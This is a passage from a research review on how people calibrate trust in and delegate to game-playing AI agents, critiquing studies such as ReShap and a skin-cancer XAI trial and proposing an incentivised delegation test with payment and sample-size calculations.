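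Lower trust can be well calibrated, since an expert who notices more of the system's errors should trust it less. But an expert may also trust it less because they dislike being told what to do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to count how often experts accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice.

*When expert advice fails to reduce the productivity gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports an experiment on what chess players lose by refusing good advice. Players at tournaments evaluated positions from past games and could revise their answers after seeing those of a stronger or weaker adviser. Most stuck to their own ideas, according to Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?*, and the best players were the most likely to accept advice that would help them.

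The stronger players could have raised their share of correct answers by 22 percentage points, and the weaker ones by 30, if they had followed good advice whenever it was likely to help. Both groups substantially under-relied on advice, and the weaker players, who needed help most, lost more as a result. The experiment tested advice in general, though, so it doesn't show how an AI agent's explanations would have affected reliance. Taking advice on one position also requires less trust than letting an agent play a whole game.

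These findings also make it important to measure skill properly. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, 529 people played a decision game with help from an intelligent assistant. The researchers measured each person's expertise separately from their self-reported familiarity with the task, because less skilled people may overestimate themselves. Most StarCraft studies recruited people by hours of play, which is easy to ask about but indicates little about how strong a player is. A rating or a short test would measure skill better.

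Chess also lets researchers record reliance move by move. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, a person and an AI share one side of the board. Before each move, the person chooses either to name a type of piece for the AI to move or to move a piece of the type the AI names. These choices show how the person's preference changes during a game, which a questionnaire at the end would miss. They would also show whether trust matches the AI's ability if the researchers worked out which choice was better in each position. The results might not carry over to full delegation, because the person always makes part of the decision.

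### Trust ratings in place of calibration

Recent work often uses the word "calibration" for measurements that can't show it. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) present a method for training a simple decision tree to imitate an agent. They tested the tree for Ms. Pac-Man on 50 people. Each person followed its branches to find the action it would choose in four situations, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 ("Very Low Trust") to 5 ("Very High Trust").

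The four questions test whether people can follow a diagram of a decision tree. Knowing Ms. Pac-Man doesn't help, because the tree uses unnamed numbers produced by a neural network. For example, at the first branch the reader checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81.

The paper lists the rating under the heading "Trust Calibration Task". An average rating of 4 would be about right for a good agent and much too high for a bad one. The study used one tree, collected one rating per person and didn't compare the ratings with the tree's performance, so it can't show whether people would have trusted a worse agent less, or whether they knew when this one fails. The method section also describes asking people to rate clips of the original agent and its imitation, but those ratings would show only whether people trusted the two equally.

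It is also unclear which tree people rated. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. The tree printed in *ReShap* begins with other features, and its example values are below 20. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes an earlier version of the method. Its Ms. Pac-Man tree uses features 2, 4 and 12, with thresholds in the thousands, so people in the *ReShap* study probably rated that earlier tree.

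Qian and colleagues could have run a better test with one of their Ms. Pac-Man agents, which chose the same action at every step of its recorded games. Anyone could predict its next move perfectly, but an agent that never changes its action can hardly play well. If people who saw its tree had trusted it as much as they trusted the good agents, the researchers would have learned that the trees make agents seem trustworthy whatever their ability.

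A larger experiment did compare trust with performance, though on skin images and not games. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (May 2026) asked 418 people in the UK with no special training to judge an AI system that looks for skin cancer. Each person saw 15 images, each with the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that result was and a saliency map. For each image, they rated from 0 to 100 their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

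Beforehand, people received one of five introductions. The most basic had no examples. Three others showed confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. The fifth also explained that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly can greatly change the AI's answer. Ventura and colleagues then calculated how far people's judgments were from several measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the 15 images they saw.

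Explaining the limitation was the only change to the introduction that made a fairly reliable difference, and only to ratings of individual images. These ratings differed statistically significantly from those with the basic introduction in only three of the six comparisons for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. On a general questionnaire about trust, the differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's prior attitudes and knowledge. There was no clear difference between encouraging and discouraging examples, and people did not become better calibrated over the 15 images.

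The set of images people saw seemed to matter more than the introduction. It explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the introduction added about 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing, but some of the effect may come from how the gap is measured. If everyone rated their trust at 70 for every image, people who saw an AI that was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated, and people who saw one that was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off, even though nobody had noticed a difference. The set of images explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

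People also barely distinguished between the three ratings, which had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93, so researchers may learn little by adding more questions about trust. The experiment measured stated trust, not reliance, because nobody had to decide whether to follow the AI. The result gives game reviewers reason to doubt that a warning label for an agent will be enough. A warning such as "weak against early air attacks" could be more useful than one about blurred images because the player would know when to take over, but this is untested.

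### Proposals for more objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, want researchers to measure what explanations enable people to do. They argue that ratings of understanding or confidence record only opinions, and that small changes in wording may affect them. Their suggestions include the following, with examples here from StarCraft:

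| Measure | Example | A drawback they list |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will it buy marines? | It may be easy to guess, and says little about a long game |
| Identify the goal | Is it trying to win or only to survive? | Researchers must train agents with different goals |
| Identify the next sub-goal | Is it preparing to expand? | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Say what would change the action | What would make it retreat? | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computing |
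| Work with the agent | Does the team score more? | The team may do well without any explanation |

Towers and colleagues later used the second measure, which is objective, in their Ms. Pac-Man experiment and found that many people were confident of wrong answers.

The fourth measure is the most relevant to a reviewer because the answer is a condition under which the agent changes its action, which the reviewer can watch for. But the agent may have a good reason to change, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it plays well under the new condition. Gyevnar and Towers say that an explanation for debugging may not help end users calibrate their trust. None of the measures they list involves a person deciding when to let an agent take over.

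Other proposals don't involve people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) learns logical rules that describe an agent's behaviour and calculates measures from them. One measure, how often the rules for an action apply, indicates how well that part of the agent's behaviour generalises. Others compare sets of rules to show when an agent has learned a skill or when several agents have come to agree. Developers could use these measures to find situations worth testing, but the measures can't show how a reviewer will respond to the rules.

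Some of the apparent benefit of an explanation may come just from having one on the screen. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) shows one way to check this. People practised chess puzzles about forks and pins with recommended moves. One group received no explanations, another received explanations that taught the tactic, and a third received "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but offer no real help. If placebic explanations raise trust as much as real ones, the increase does not come from the content.

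### A test with something at stake

The test below combines these elements for a strategy game. In the closest existing experiment, CAMEL's, StarCraft players chose when to hand over some of their marines to an agent, but the agent's faults were deliberately added to suit the explanations.

1. Choose a strong agent and a weak one. An early version from training can serve as the weak agent, or developers can add noise to the strong one's network as Dodge and colleagues did. Give both neutral names and hide their win rates. If possible, also include two agents with similar win rates and different weaknesses, since reviewers can't tell those apart by general skill.

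2. Collect saved positions in which to test people, and keep them out of the games that people study beforehand. Include situations outside the usual, such as very early attacks or opponents trained to exploit the agent. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents gave no hint of its worst weakness, and a test that uses only ordinary games would reward the same misplaced trust.

3. Play out every position many times, with the agent and with people of the reviewers' strength, to find out who does better. Do this before the reviewers make their choices, so that nobody can adjust the definition of good play to suit the results.

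4. Measure the reviewers' skill, then divide them at random into three groups: one with replays only, one with replays and real explanations, and one with replays and placebic explanations. Give all three the same amount of time.

5. At each test position, ask for the chance that the agent will play well and then for a choice to delegate or keep control. Don't reveal the results until the end. Otherwise people will learn from the results, and the effect of the explanations will be hard to separate.

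6. Make mistakes cost money, in proportion to what they would cost in real use.

In one possible payment scheme, each reviewer starts with £10 and judges 20 positions with each agent. The strong agent plays well in 15 of its 20 positions and the weak agent in five. Reviewers lose 30p each time they delegate a position the agent plays badly and 10p each time they don't delegate one it plays well.

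| Strategy | Bad delegations | Missed good ones | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delegate | 20 | 0 | £6.00 |
| Never delegate | 0 | 20 | £2.00 |
| Always trust the strong agent, never the weak one | 5 | 5 | £2.00 |
| Choose correctly every time | 0 | 0 | £0.00 |

With these numbers, a reviewer who knows only which agent is stronger does no better than one who refuses to delegate at all. To lose less than £2, a reviewer has to know something about when each agent plays well, which the explanations are supposed to teach.

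The number of reviewers matters more than the number of positions. If people's over-reliance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a study with 40 people in each of two groups would measure the difference between the groups with a standard error of about 5.6 points. It would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 16 points. Many of the studies of game-playing agents had only 10 to 20 participants in total, too few to reliably detect a difference of that size.

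The results should include the error rates for each agent and for usual and unusual positions separately, as well as the money lost. The pattern of delegation then shows what the explanations did:

| Change compared with replays only | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| More delegation in good and bad situations alike | The explanations are persuasive |
| Less delegation in both | They make people suspicious of the agent in general |
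| More in good situations and less in bad ones | They improve calibration |
| Higher stated trust, same delegation | They change what people say but not what they do |
| Better choices in usual positions only | People have learned the agent's habits but not its limits |
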